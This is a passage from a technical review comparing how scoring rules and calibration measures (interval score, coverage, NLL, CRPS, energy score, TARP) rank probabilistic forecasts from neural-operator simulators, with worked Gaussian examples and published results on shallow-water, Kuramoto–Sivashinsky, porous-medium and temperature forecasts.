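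Min and colleagues present this method as a warning. In practice, they are concerned about methods whose intervals depend on random steps in training, because a researcher could retrain several times and report the run with the narrowest intervals. They recommend also measuring how much the interval for the same input changes from run to run.

### The interval score

The interval score combines coverage and width. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y,

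interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y is inside. At the 80% level, 2/α is 10. In the five-case example, the second outcome lies 0.5 above its interval, so that forecast scores 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8. The other four score their widths, and the average is 5. At the 95% level, each unit of distance costs 40.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising u by a small ε adds ε to the width and reduces the penalty by (2/α)ε whenever the outcome lies above u. These changes cancel in expectation when the outcome lies above u with probability α/2, so u is then the true 1 − α/2 quantile. The same argument applies to l. The score depends only on l and u, so it is not strictly proper for the whole distribution.

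The interval score penalizes the trick of Min and colleagues. If the two error clusters are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and lie 10 units either side of the prediction, which roughly reproduces the reported widths, the trick reduces the average width by 3% but raises the expected interval score from 22.8 to 25.9. The score also distinguishes the two forecasts for smooth and rough porous media, both of which have 95% coverage on average. The expected score is 12.4 for intervals of the same width for every medium and 9.4 for intervals adapted to each kind of medium.

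Gneiting describes an experiment in which each outcome is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 around a mean that varies from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the mean. The climatological forecaster always forecasts the distribution of outcomes over all cases. The third forecaster, which Gneiting credits to the meteorologist Tom Hamill, picks one of three wrong forecasts at random each time: one too low, one too high and one too wide. The widths in the table are Gneiting's, and the other columns follow from the definitions.

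| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| Climatological | 90% | 4.65 | 5.83 |
| Hamill's | 89.4% | 3.62 | 4.61 |

Hamill's forecaster never states the right distribution, yet its errors offset one another so well that its PIT histogram is almost flat.

Coverage also doesn't measure how far the misses fall outside the interval. Gneiting compared two methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a ridge on the border of Oregon and Washington. One was a standard time-series model, and the other also used measurements from nearby sites. The table gives averages of the monthly results from May to November 2003, with the scores converted to the formula above.

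| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (m/s) | Interval score (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series model | 90.4% | 6.48 | 8.96 |
| Model with nearby sites | 88.4% | 5.31 | 7.64 |

The time-series model had better coverage, but the model with nearby sites had 18% narrower intervals and smaller misses. Subtracting the interval width from the interval score, then dividing by 2/α and by the share of misses, gives an average miss of about 1.0 m/s for the model with nearby sites and 1.3 m/s for the time-series model. The model with nearby sites also had the better interval score in every month.

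A single infinitely wide interval makes the average score infinite and therefore useless. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) therefore averages the score over finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Without that share, readers could not tell whether a forecaster had improved its average by issuing infinite intervals for the hardest cases.

Other combinations of coverage and width are less sound. When coverage reaches the nominal level, the coverage width-based criterion equals the average interval width divided by the range of the outcomes. Below that level, it multiplies this ratio by a factor that grows exponentially with the shortfall. With the usual settings and a nominal level of 95%, the criterion roughly doubles when coverage falls from 95% to 94.9%. It is also zero for intervals of zero width, however often they miss. It is not a safe target for a network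 to minimise, although Wibbeke and colleagues rate it as one of the two most dependable measures in their tests.

### Coverage on average and in a given situation

Haußmann and colleagues define coverage as an average over test cases, training sets and random steps in training. Coverage measured on one trained network doesn't show how much the value would change with retraining. They add that, without further assumptions, methods typically cannot guarantee conditional coverage, which is coverage for a fixed input.

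Researchers can get closer to conditional coverage by dividing the test cases into groups, but the choice of groups matters. The expected normalised calibration error, the other measure that Wibbeke and colleagues rate as most dependable, groups cases by their predicted standard deviation and compares that value with the typical error in each group. It can't detect the problem with equal intervals for smooth and rough media, because if the predicted standard deviation is the same for every medium, all the cases fall in one group, where it matches the typical error. Grouping by the roughness of the medium reveals the problem.

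Coverage can be close to nominal overall but far from it in particular situations. Franzoni and colleagues evaluated the cloud forecasts on about 3.1 million test points. For cloud fraction, the share of the sky that cloud covers, the one-standard-deviation intervals contained 72% of outcomes overall, slightly more than the nominal 68%. The researchers then divided the points into 18 situations. Coverage was only 44% for thick, partial cover by clouds of mixed water and ice (5% of the test data), and 83% for full cover by thick mixed clouds (15%).

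Franzoni and colleagues conclude that the network understates its uncertainty in the first of these situations. However, they defined the situations by the true cloud properties, which are the outcomes the network predicts. Even a perfect forecast can fail to have nominal coverage in such groups. For example, if outcomes follow a standard Gaussian and the forecast is always that same Gaussian, its 95% interval contains none of the outcomes above 2. When Franzoni and colleagues grouped the points by predicted cloud properties instead, they found mostly slight over-coverage wherever they had enough data. Groups based on the input or the forecast are fairer, and they are more useful because a user can identify them before knowing the outcome.

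### Covering every cell at once

When each cell's interval has 95% coverage, the whole field can lie inside its intervals much less than 95% of the time. For 100 independent cells, the probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. To cover the whole field with 95% probability, each interval must be wider. The table gives the required half-widths for independent Gaussian cells.

| Number of cells | Chance that all are inside their 95% intervals | Half-width needed to cover all cells 95% of the time |
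|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.96 standard deviations |
| 10 | 60% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.47 |
| 4,096 | below 10⁻⁹¹ | 4.37 |

A simultaneous band is a set of intervals meant to contain the whole field. The band can be narrower when cells are correlated, and if all the cells rise and fall together, 1.96 standard deviations are enough. With a large ensemble, one can find the right width directly by computing each member's distance from the ensemble mean in every cell, in units of that cell's standard deviation, and recording the member's largest distance. The 95th percentile of these maxima, multiplied by a cell's standard deviation, gives the half-width of the band in that cell.

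The relevant kind of coverage depends on the question. An engineer who needs the pressure at one well can use the interval for that cell, but one who needs to know whether the pressure exceeds a limit anywhere needs a simultaneous band.

### Joint calibration tests

A simultaneous band tests only the largest deviation in the field. A highest-density region is the smallest region that contains a given share of the forecast probability. An outcome lies in the 95% region if more than 5% of samples drawn from the forecast have a lower forecast density than the outcome. This check requires a density, as the joint NLL does.

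For a Gaussian field with 4,096 cells, testing the coverage of the highest-density region is very strict. If the forecast standard deviation is 2% too small everywhere, each cell's 95% interval still covers 94.5% of outcomes, but the 95% highest-density region for the whole field covers only about 42%. Small errors in spread accumulate over thousands of cells, so a forecast that fails the test is not necessarily poor for practical purposes.

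Coverage tests based on highest-density regions can also fail to detect poor forecasts. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a forecast passes at every level if it ignores its input and always gives the overall distribution. The paper also constructs a biased forecast that passes. Its own test, TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), needs only samples. Lemos and colleagues developed it for inferring unknown parameters from data, but it applies equally to predicted fields.

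For each test case, TARP picks a random reference point and computes the share of members that are closer to it than the outcome is. In the two-cell example used for the energy score, the members were (13, 20), (10, 24) and (13, 24), and the outcome was (10, 20). If the reference point is (13, 16), the outcome is 5 away and the members are 4, 8.5 and 8 away, so the share is one third. For a correct forecast with many members, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test cases, like PIT values.

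Lemos and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a forecast is correct if it has the right coverage at every level for every rule that chooses the reference point from the input. The reference point must depend on the input. In an experiment with a forecast that ignored its input, TARP missed the problem when the reference points were independent of the input but detected it when they were placed near one of the observations. The theorem requires the right coverage for all such rules, but an actual test tries only a few, so passing the test is only evidence that the forecast is correct.

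TARP was also tested on reconstructions of distorted galaxy images with 16 by 16 pixels, using 500 cases and 1,000 samples per case. It passed an exact sampling method and detected the bias in an approximate one based on diffusion.

A third approach reduces the field to a single number, such as its average over all cells, and checks the calibration of that number. One computes the number for the outcome and for each member, then records the outcome's rank among the members. The histogram of ranks should be flat. Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, list single-number summaries that test different features, including the average, the variance across cells and a measure of how similar neighbouring values are. They also penalize departures from a flat histogram during training.

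These tests can detect errors that barely change the energy score. One example is a forecast for the earlier 64 by 64 Gaussian field, in which the correlation at a distance of r cells is e^(−r/4). The forecast gets every cell's distribution right but treats the cells as independent. The table gives its approximate coverage at the 95% level.

| What the 95% region or interval describes | Coverage |
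|---|---|
| Each cell separately | 95% |
| Distance to a random reference field | Just under 75% |
| Highest-density region of the whole field | About two thirds |
| Average over the field | 17% |

The reference field is the forecast mean plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The average over the field reveals the failure because independent errors largely cancel, so the forecast's uncertainty for that average is far too small. For a user who needs total rainfall over a river basin, this failure matters more than perfect coverage in each cell.

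Each summary tests only one feature, so the choice of summary determines which errors the test can find. Laajil and colleagues propose projecting the field onto the principal components of the forecast, which are the patterns along which its members vary most. In their simulations with Gaussian distributions, this detected every kind of error they tried, including errors in correlation. But it would probably miss the error in the table. A forecast with independent cells of equal variance varies equally along every pattern, so its principal components are essentially random. Along a random pattern, the variance of the true field is close to that of the forecast.

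## Why the measures can rank the same forecasts differently

The energy score, the NLL and coverage can rank the same forecasts in three different orders, even with unlimited test data. A single Gaussian variable is enough to show this. In this case, the energy score reduces to the CRPS, and all three measures have short formulas.

### Four forecasts of one number

Let the outcome be y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent standard Gaussian variables. Here x represents what a simulator can learn from its input, and ε represents what remains uncertain. This example extends one in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). The ideal forecast is N(x, 1), a Gaussian with mean x and variance 1. An overconfident forecast has the same mean but half the standard deviation, and an underconfident one has the same mean but twice the standard deviation.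 An uninformed forecast ignores x and is always N(0, 2), the distribution of y over all cases.

For a forecast N(x, σ²), the difference between a draw and the outcome has variance 1 + σ², and the difference between two draws has variance 2σ². A Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has a mean absolute value of s√(2/π), so

expected CRPS = [√(2(1 + σ²)) − σ]/√π.

The expected squared error of the mean is 1, which gives

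expected NLL = ½ log(2π) + log σ + 1/(2σ²).

The 95% interval extends 1.96σ on either side of x and contains the outcome with probability 2Φ(1.96σ) − 1. The uninformed forecast gets the same score as a perfect forecast of a variable with standard deviation √2.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected NLL | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(x, 1) | 0.564 | 1.419 | 95% |
| Overconfident, N(x, ¼) | 0.610 | 2.226 | 67% |
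| Underconfident, N(x, 4) | 0.656 | 1.737 | 99.99% |
| Uninformed, N(0, 2) | 0.798 | 1.766 | 95% |

The overconfident forecast is second best on the CRPS but worst on the NLL, and its coverage is the furthest from 95%. The uninformed forecast is worst on the CRPS, even though its coverage is exactly 95%.

The scores can also agree. Gneiting and colleagues compared four forecasts over 10,000 simulated cases: the ideal forecast, the uninformed forecast, Hamill's, and another whose errors also cancel out. The CRPS and the NLL ranked them in the same order, but none was as overconfident as N(x, ¼).

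### The price of ignorance and the price of miscalibration

Splitting each score into uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration explains why the overconfident and uninformed forecasts swap ranks. The three forecasts centred on x contain the same information, so they have the same resolution, which is the uninformed forecast's score minus the ideal forecast's. Each one's miscalibration is its score minus the ideal forecast's.

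| Score | Value of knowing x | Cost of halving the standard deviation | Cost of doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.234 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| NLL | 0.347 | 0.807 | 0.318 |

Knowing x improves the CRPS by five times as much as the overconfidence worsens it. With the NLL, the penalty for overconfidence is more than twice the gain from knowing x.

The result depends on how much x varies. If x had standard deviation k instead of 1, the uninformed forecast would have standard deviation √(1 + k²), and its NLL would exceed the ideal one by ½ log(1 + k²). When k is above about 2.0, this excess is larger than the overconfident forecast's 0.807, so the overconfident forecast has the better NLL. It already has the better CRPS when k is above 0.41, so the two scores rank this pair differently only when k is between 0.41 and 2.0. A simulator that removes nearly all the uncertainty about its output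 can therefore be badly overconfident and still beat an uninformed forecast on both scores.

Coverage gives no credit for knowing x, whatever the value of k.

### Too narrow or too wide

The CRPS penalizes a forecast twice as much for doubling the standard deviation as for halving it. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves this for a distribution of any shape. The proof needs only the fact that the CRPS divergence is symmetric between forecast and truth and has the same units as the forecast variable. By symmetry, forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 gets the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. Halving every value in the second case turns it into a forecast of ½ when the truth is 1, and halves the penalty. The same argument works for any factor *k*, so a forecast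 that is *k* times too wide is penalized *k* times as much as one that is *k* times too narrow. It also applies to the energy score in any number of dimensions.

Whether the NLL penalizes understating the scale more than overstating it by the same factor depends on the shape of the distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it does for Gaussian, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions. The reverse is true for the inverse gamma distribution, and the two penalties are equal for the Cauchy distribution. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) cautioned that scoring rules do not generally favor wide or narrow forecasts. This is right for the NLL, but the later theorem shows that the CRPS does favor one over the other when the scale is overstated or understated by the same factor.

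Buchweitz and colleagues also looked for the effect in real forecasts, whose shapes are never exactly right. They re-ranked ten leading teams that predicted weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. The four teams with the widest forecasts placed two ranks higher on average under the NLL than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest placed 1.75 ranks higher under the CRPS. They then shifted the distributions of summer temperature extremes simulated by 30 climate models to match the observed mean at each location. Where a distribution was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average CRPS divergence improved for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence improved for all 30. When the simulated and observed distributions have the same shape, the theorems guarantee the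 CRPS result for any shape, but the Kullback–Leibler result only for certain shapes, such as the Gaussian. Both results appeared here even though the shapes did not match exactly.

Similar differences appear when a network cannot express the right answer. Suppose a network must state one Gaussian standard deviation for both the smooth and the rough porous media, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The expected CRPS is lowest at 1.88 and the expected NLL at √5, or 2.24, while 95% coverage, averaged over the two media, requires 2.52. Even if training succeeded, the network's 95% intervals would have 89% coverage if it were trained on the CRPS and 93% if it were trained on the NLL.

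### Whose costs the CRPS counts

The CRPS ranks a forecast with 67% coverage above one with 95%. Whether that ranking is appropriate depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose an engineer must reserve pumping capacity before the demand y is known. Each unit of surplus costs 1, and each unit of shortage costs r. The capacity that minimizes expected cost under the forecast is its quantile at level r/(1 + r), which is the median for r = 1 and the 97.5% quantile for r = 39. The table gives the engineer's expected cost when capacity is chosen this way from each of the four forecasts.

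| Forecast | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.80 | 1.27 | 2.34 |
| Overconfident | 0.80 | 1.35 | 4.44 |
| Underconfident | 0.80 | 1.51 | 3.92 |
| Uninformed | 1.13 | 1.80 | 3.31 |

When shortage and surplus cost the same, only the median matters, and the overconfident forecast does as well as the ideal one. At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, the forecasts rank in the same order as under the CRPS. At 39 to 1, the uninformed forecast is the best of the three imperfect ones and the overconfident forecast is the worst, the same order as when they are ranked by how far their coverage is from 95%.

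The CRPS is an average of such costs over all quantile levels, with the two unit costs scaled to add up to 2. After scaling, the costs at a ratio of 39 to 1 are only 0.12 to 0.22, compared with 0.80 to 1.13 when the unit costs are equal, so the middle of the distribution largely determines the average. An engineer designing for rare shortages should therefore not choose a simulator by its CRPS.

### Spread in the wrong cells

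The earlier forecast gives half of a field's independent Gaussian cells a variance of 0.1 and the rest a variance of 1.9, when the true variance is 1 in every cell. Its total variance is correct but wrongly distributed across the cells. With two cells, one of each kind, its energy score is 4% higher than that of the true distribution. With 4,096 cells it is 0.0025% higher, because in high dimension the score depends almost entirely on bias and total variance.

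Coverage and NLL do change. The 95% intervals contain 46% of outcomes in the cells with too little variance and 99.3% in those with too much, an average of about 73%. The pointwise Gaussian NLL rises by 3.35 per cell in the first group and by 0.08 in the second, an average of about 1.7.

A forecast whose standard deviation is 2% too large in every cell is nearly perfect. Its coverage is 95.4%, and its NLL is only 0.0004 per cell too high. Yet its energy score over the whole field is 0.01% above the minimum, four times the excess of the forecast with misplaced spread, so the energy score ranks the much worse forecast as better.

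Average coverage can miss milder errors in the predicted standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10% too small in half the cells and 17% too large in the other half, average coverage is still 95%. These errors do raise the pointwise NLL, but only by 0.017 per cell, which a researcher could easily overlook.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested how calibration measures and scores respond to errors of about this size. They simulated perfectly calibrated Gaussian predictions, introduced known errors, and counted an error as detected if a measure became at least 3% worse. When they multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9, most measures based on coverage or binning detected the error and the proper scores generally did not. The 3% threshold explains much of this difference. Such an error raises the expected CRPS of a Gaussian forecast by only 0.26%, so the CRPS would not reach the threshold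 even with unlimited data. The gap between coverage and its nominal level starts near zero, so almost any change in it is large in relative terms. Ziel and Berk's objection to comparing scores by relative change applies here too.

In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9. Of the proper scores, only the NLL reliably became worse, and they say the others wrongly indicated an improvement. But the change may often have made the predictions more accurate. The simulated predictions were the true values plus noise, and shrinking them also shrinks the noise. This lowers the expected squared error whenever the true value is within about 4.4 noise standard deviations of zero. The stated uncertainty no longer fits the predictions, however, so a score that rewards accuracy can improve even as calibration gets worse.

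### Missing correlation

Suppose that two cells each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.8. A forecast with the right distribution in each cell but no correlation has perfect coverage in both cells and the lowest possible pointwise NLL. Its energy score is 2.9% too high. Its joint NLL is too high by

−½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51,

because the average squared-error term is the same as for the true distribution and only the determinant differs.

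The error matters to anyone who combines the two cells' values. Their average has a true variance of 0.9, but the forecast implies 0.5, so the 95% interval for the average contains only 86% of outcomes. Their difference has a true variance of 0.4, but the forecast implies 2, so the interval for the difference is far too wide.

The table compares this forecast with one that has the correct correlation but a standard deviation 50% too large in both cells. The first three numeric columns give the increase over the value for the true distribution.

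| Forecast | Energy score | Pointwise NLL, per cell | Joint NLL | Coverage in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 2.9% | 0 | 0.51 | 95% |
| Standard deviation 50% too large | 5.0% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 99.7% |

The forecast with the correct correlation ranks first only on the joint NLL. The energy scores here are expected values, so more test cases would not change their order. Ziel and Berk are right that an increase of 3% can be statistically clear, but the missing correlation still raises the energy score less than the other error does.

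### Errors and responses

The next table compares these errors and some others in a field of 4,096 cells, each with variance 1. The cells are Gaussian and independent unless noted otherwise. For missing correlation, the cells form pairs with a correlation of 0.8. For wrong tails, the outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, and the forecast is a Gaussian with the right mean and variance. In the last row, the forecast for each cell is the uninformed N(0, 2). The table lists each score as an increase over the true distribution's score.

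| Error | Energy score | Pointwise Gaussian NLL, per cell | Joint NLL, per cell | Coverage of 95% cell intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of half a standard deviation | 12% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 92% |
| Too little spread (half) | 8% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 67% |
| Too much spread (double) | 16% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 99.99% |
| Misplaced spread (variance 0.1 or 1.9) | 0.0025% | 1.72 | 1.72 | 73% |
| Missing correlation | 0.002% | 0 | 0.26 | 95% |
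| Wrong tails | practically 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 94.7% |
| No information | 41% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 95% |

The energy score ranks lack of information as the worst error in the table, while both NLLs rank misplaced spread worst and coverage ranks too little spread worst. The CRPS averaged over cells responds more strongly than the energy score to misplaced spread (10%) and wrong tails (0.4%), but not at all to missing correlation.

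Some of these disagreements reflect different purposes. One way to tell is to ask whether a sensible user could want either ranking. As the engineer's costs show, a user could prefer too little spread to too much, or the reverse, and the same is true of an overconfident forecast and an uninformed one. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such conflicts between proper scores as unavoidable and conclude that the choice of score has to follow from the application. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes earlier work in which different weighted scores correspond to different utility functions. If high values matter most, for example, one can multiply the integrand of the CRPS by a weight that grows with the threshold, and the score stays proper. Weighting also changes the asymmetry between wide and narrow forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues show that for positive quantities a weight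 of 1/t at threshold t removes this asymmetry.

Misplaced spread is a more serious fault, although it does not matter to a user who needs only the overall size of the error across the field. A map of uncertainty should show where the prediction is unreliable, and this one is wrong in every cell. The energy score's weak response to misplaced spread in large fields is a defect, even though the score is strictly proper. It also affects training, because minimising the energy score of a large field gives a network only a weak signal for putting its spread in the right cells.

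Pointwise NLL and cell coverage do not penalize missing correlation because they evaluate each cell separately. This is misleading only when they are used to support a claim about several cells together, such as a total or a maximum. Coverage also ignores how informative a forecast is. This makes it a poor way to rank simulators, but it is also why coverage can reveal overconfidence that a score would miss when the mean is accurate.

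None of the measures in the table detects wrong tails well. The pointwise Gaussian NLL cannot detect them at all, the joint NLL rises by only 0.05 per cell, and coverage at the 95% level is almost right. At the 99% level, coverage is 97.9%, so about twice as many outcomes as stated fall outside the interval. Outcomes with a forecast probability of 1 in 10,000 happen about 40 times as often as that. Anyone who relies on probabilities that small needs to check them directly, by counting how often outcomes exceed the corresponding quantiles.

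## Measured disagreement in neural operators

The disagreements calculated so far for Gaussian fields also appear in trained networks. Bülte and colleagues provide the fullest evidence, reporting the energy score, the NLL and coverage together for neural operators on several equations and on real temperature data.

### Five networks and a check on total spread

Bülte and colleagues compared five forecasts built on the same neural operator. Two come from networks trained on the energy score. One, called energy-score dropout here, applies dropout to the network's internal units and Fourier frequencies. The other, energy-score Gaussian, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each cell. The remaining three come from networks trained only to predict the field: ordinary dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and a deterministic network with no spread.

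They trained every network ten times from different random seeds and drew 100 samples per test case, but the energy-score networks drew only three samples per case during training. Because the dropout rate strongly affects the shape of the forecast, they tuned it separately for each method. Their energy score treats the whole field as one vector. Their NLL is pointwise and Gaussian, and their coverage is the share of cells whose true value falls inside the cell's 95% interval. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing a score for whole fields with two measures that evaluate one cell at a time.

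They also report the error of the mean forecast, in the same units as the energy score, and this allows a useful check. For a large field with one correct answer, let e be the distance from the forecast mean to that answer and V the total forecast variance. The earlier approximation then becomes

ES ≈ √(e² + V) − √(V/2).

With no spread, the energy score equals e. Its minimum is e/√2, or about 0.71e, when V = e². A ratio of energy score to error near 0.71 therefore indicates that the total spread is right, regardless of where in the field it lies.

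### Collapsed variance in shallow-water forecasts

The shallow-water equations describe the flow of a thin layer of fluid, here on a rotating sphere the size of the Earth. Bülte and colleagues simulated 5,000 training cases and 500 test cases on a grid of 128 by 256 cells. They trained the networks partly on the networks' own output, which usually makes long rollouts more stable. The table gives the results for forecasts one hour ahead.

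| Forecast | Error of the mean | Energy score | Average CRPS | NLL | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-score dropout | 0.297 | 0.222 | 0.090 | −0.46 | 98.3% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.302 | 0.237 | 0.094 | 0.89 | 60.2% | 0.26 |
| Energy-score Gaussian | 0.387 | 0.274 | 0.156 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7% | 0.08 |
| Deterministic | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.124 | – | – | – |
| Laplace | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.24 | 91.0% | 1.09 |

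The energy-score Gaussian network beats the Laplace approximation by 13% on the energy score, but its 95% intervals miss 97% of outcomes. Bülte and colleagues attribute its very high NLL to a predicted variance that collapses to zero, possibly because the optimisation failed. For example, an error of 0.1 gives an NLL of 2 × 10¹⁰ when the predicted standard deviation is 0.0000005.

But the variance can't have collapsed everywhere, because the energy score would then equal the error of the mean, 0.387. The score is 0.274, or 0.71 times that error, so the total spread is almost exactly right for the size of the error. Nearly all of the spread is apparently in a small part of the network's output, either a minority of cells or one of the predicted variables. This is an extreme form of the misplaced spread in the earlier Gaussian example.

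The CRPS supports this explanation. The deterministic network's average absolute error per cell is 0.39 times the error of its mean field. If the same ratio holds for the energy-score Gaussian network, its CRPS would be about 0.153 with no spread, compared with its actual CRPS of 0.156. Its spread therefore brings no benefit in a typical cell, although it lowers the energy score of the whole field by 29%. The Laplace approximation also has a lower CRPS than the energy-score Gaussian network.

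The problem is less severe when the network isn't trained on its own output. The energy-score Gaussian network then has an energy score of 0.2208, practically the same as the 0.2202 of energy-score dropout. But its intervals cover 69% of outcomes, compared with 98% for dropout, and its NLL is still about 2.5 × 10⁷.

### A deterministic winner at ten hours

At ten hours, each of the three measures prefers a different forecast.

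| Forecast | Error of the mean | Energy score | NLL | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Energy-score Gaussian | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.1% |
| Energy-score dropout | 1.24 | 0.99 | 5.4 | 49% |
| Laplace | 1.54 | 1.26 | 6.5 | 58% |
| Ordinary dropout | 910,000 | 750,000 | 22 | 35% |

The deterministic network has the lowest energy score, energy-score dropout has the lowest NLL, and Laplace has the coverage closest to 95%. The deterministic network does best on the energy score because its prediction is much more accurate. The mean error of energy-score dropout is 35% larger. A forecast without spread still isn't the right choice, because adding spread of the right total size to the deterministic prediction would lower its energy score to about 0.65.

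Energy-score dropout also has too little spread. Its ratio of energy score to error is 0.80. Given its low coverage, this implies a total standard deviation of about 0.4 times the error. Gaussian intervals that narrow would contain about 55% of outcomes, close to the 49% observed. With the right total spread, the dropout model's energy score would have been about 0.88, better than the deterministic network's despite a less accurate mean.

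The last row of the table shows another kind of disagreement. The standard deviation of ordinary dropout's energy score between runs is about three times its average, which is what one runaway run among ten would produce. The same thing happens to energy-score dropout when it isn't trained on its own output. Its average energy score at ten hours is about 2,700, compared with 1.13 for the deterministic network, yet its NLL of 6.1 is the best of all the methods. If errors and predicted standard deviations grow by the same factor, the energy score also grows by that factor, but the NLL rises only by its logarithm and coverage doesn't change. The energy score is therefore the right warning here for a user who needs a stable forecast, although an average dominated by one run is a poor guide to the other nine.

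### Similar energy scores with different coverage

For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the networks received 20 time steps and predicted the next 20 at once. The two networks trained on the energy score differ by only 2% in that score, but their coverage is very different.

| Forecast | Energy score | NLL | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-score Gaussian | 0.608 | 1.23 | 94.0% | 3.26 |
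| Energy-score dropout | 0.620 | 3.04 | 76.4% | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.733 | 43.9 | 39.6% | 0.82 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.754 | 107 | 36.0% | 0.60 |

All three measures rank these four forecasts in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. The interval widths help explain this difference. If errors were Gaussian and equally large in every cell, intervals as wide on average as those of the energy-score Gaussian network would contain 94% of its errors, which matches the observed coverage. The same calculation for energy-score dropout gives 92%, but its actual coverage is 76%. Both networks have a ratio of energy score to error of 0.70, so their total spread is right. Dropout's low coverage therefore supports the earlier explanation that its spread is in the wrong cells or has the wrong shape.

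Ordinary dropout has the most accurate mean of any method on this equation but ranks last among the probabilistic forecasts. Its total spread is so small that the problem shows up in the energy score too.

This matters when tuning dropout rates. Bülte and colleagues trained energy-score dropout with 25 combinations of two rates, one for internal units and one for Fourier frequencies. The table gives the two combinations with the best energy scores and the two with the worst.

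| Rate for units | Rate for frequencies | Energy score | NLL | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.620 | 1.79 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.622 | 6.74 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.638 | 1.43 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.639 | 1.57 | 84% |

Of the 25 combinations of rates, the one with the second-best energy score has the worst NLL and coverage, while the one with the second-worst energy score has the best coverage and almost the best NLL. The differences in energy score are not much larger than the variation between training runs, and Bülte and colleagues caution that significant effects are hard to detect here. These small differences are also a practical problem, because someone who tuned the rates by energy score would be choosing among nearly equal values while coverage varied by about 17 percentage points.

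Other changes to the same network also improve some measures and worsen others. Drawing 50 samples per case in training instead of three improves the NLL from 3.04 to 1.92 and coverage from 76% to 80%, but makes the energy score slightly worse. Starting from a trained deterministic network improves the energy score to 0.613 and coverage to about 80%, but doubles the NLL to 6.04. A few cells with very little spread could raise the NLL this way while barely affecting coverage.

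The network architecture can also change the ranking. With a U-shaped operator, which processes the field at several resolutions, energy-score dropout has a slightly better energy score than the energy-score Gaussian network (0.656 against 0.660) and a better NLL (2.1 against 5.5). The Gaussian network has better coverage (91% against 78%) and a better CRPS. The Gaussian network's NLL varies between runs by more than its average, so the NLL ranking is weak evidence.

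### Similar coverage with different widths

On the porous-medium problem, the intervals from energy-score dropout contain 98.1% of outcomes, and those from the Laplace approximation contain 97.6%. Judged by coverage alone, the two methods are about equal and both slightly underconfident. But the dropout intervals are 36% narrower, with an average width of 0.37 against 0.57. Energy-score dropout also has the better energy score (0.057 against 0.077) and NLL (−1.34 against −0.89).

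The dropout network has the higher coverage, which Bülte and colleagues describe as better, but the other method's 97.6% is marginally closer to the nominal 95%. The difference is too small to matter, so the comparison depends on the interval widths.

Part of the advantage comes from accuracy, since the dropout network's mean prediction has a 22% smaller error. The rest seems to come from better matching the spread to where errors are large. If errors were Gaussian and equally large everywhere, intervals as wide as those of the Laplace approximation would contain 99.6% of them. The intervals actually contain 97.6%, so the miss rate is 2.4%, six times the 0.4% that this calculation implies. For energy-score dropout, the same calculation gives 98.3%, almost exactly the observed coverage.

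The NLL can be very unstable, as the other two probabilistic forecasts on this problem show. The energy-score Gaussian network and ordinary dropout have similar energy scores (0.082 and 0.083) and coverage (47% and 52%), but their NLLs are 685 and 1.6. The Gaussian network's NLL has a standard deviation of 913 between runs, so a few runs with near-zero variances probably determine its average. Both forecasts are badly overconfident, and the gap in NLL greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

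The temperature forecasts for Europe are almost equally accurate, with the errors of their mean forecasts within about 5% of one another, but their coverage ranges from 45% for ordinary dropout to 86% for energy-score dropout. The energy score and the NLL both rank energy-score dropout first. Coverage also differs clearly between land and sea for ordinary dropout and the energy-score Gaussian network. It hardly differs for the other two probabilistic forecasts, so the stated uncertainty of those two is more useful at any particular place.

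### Later studies and their missing measures

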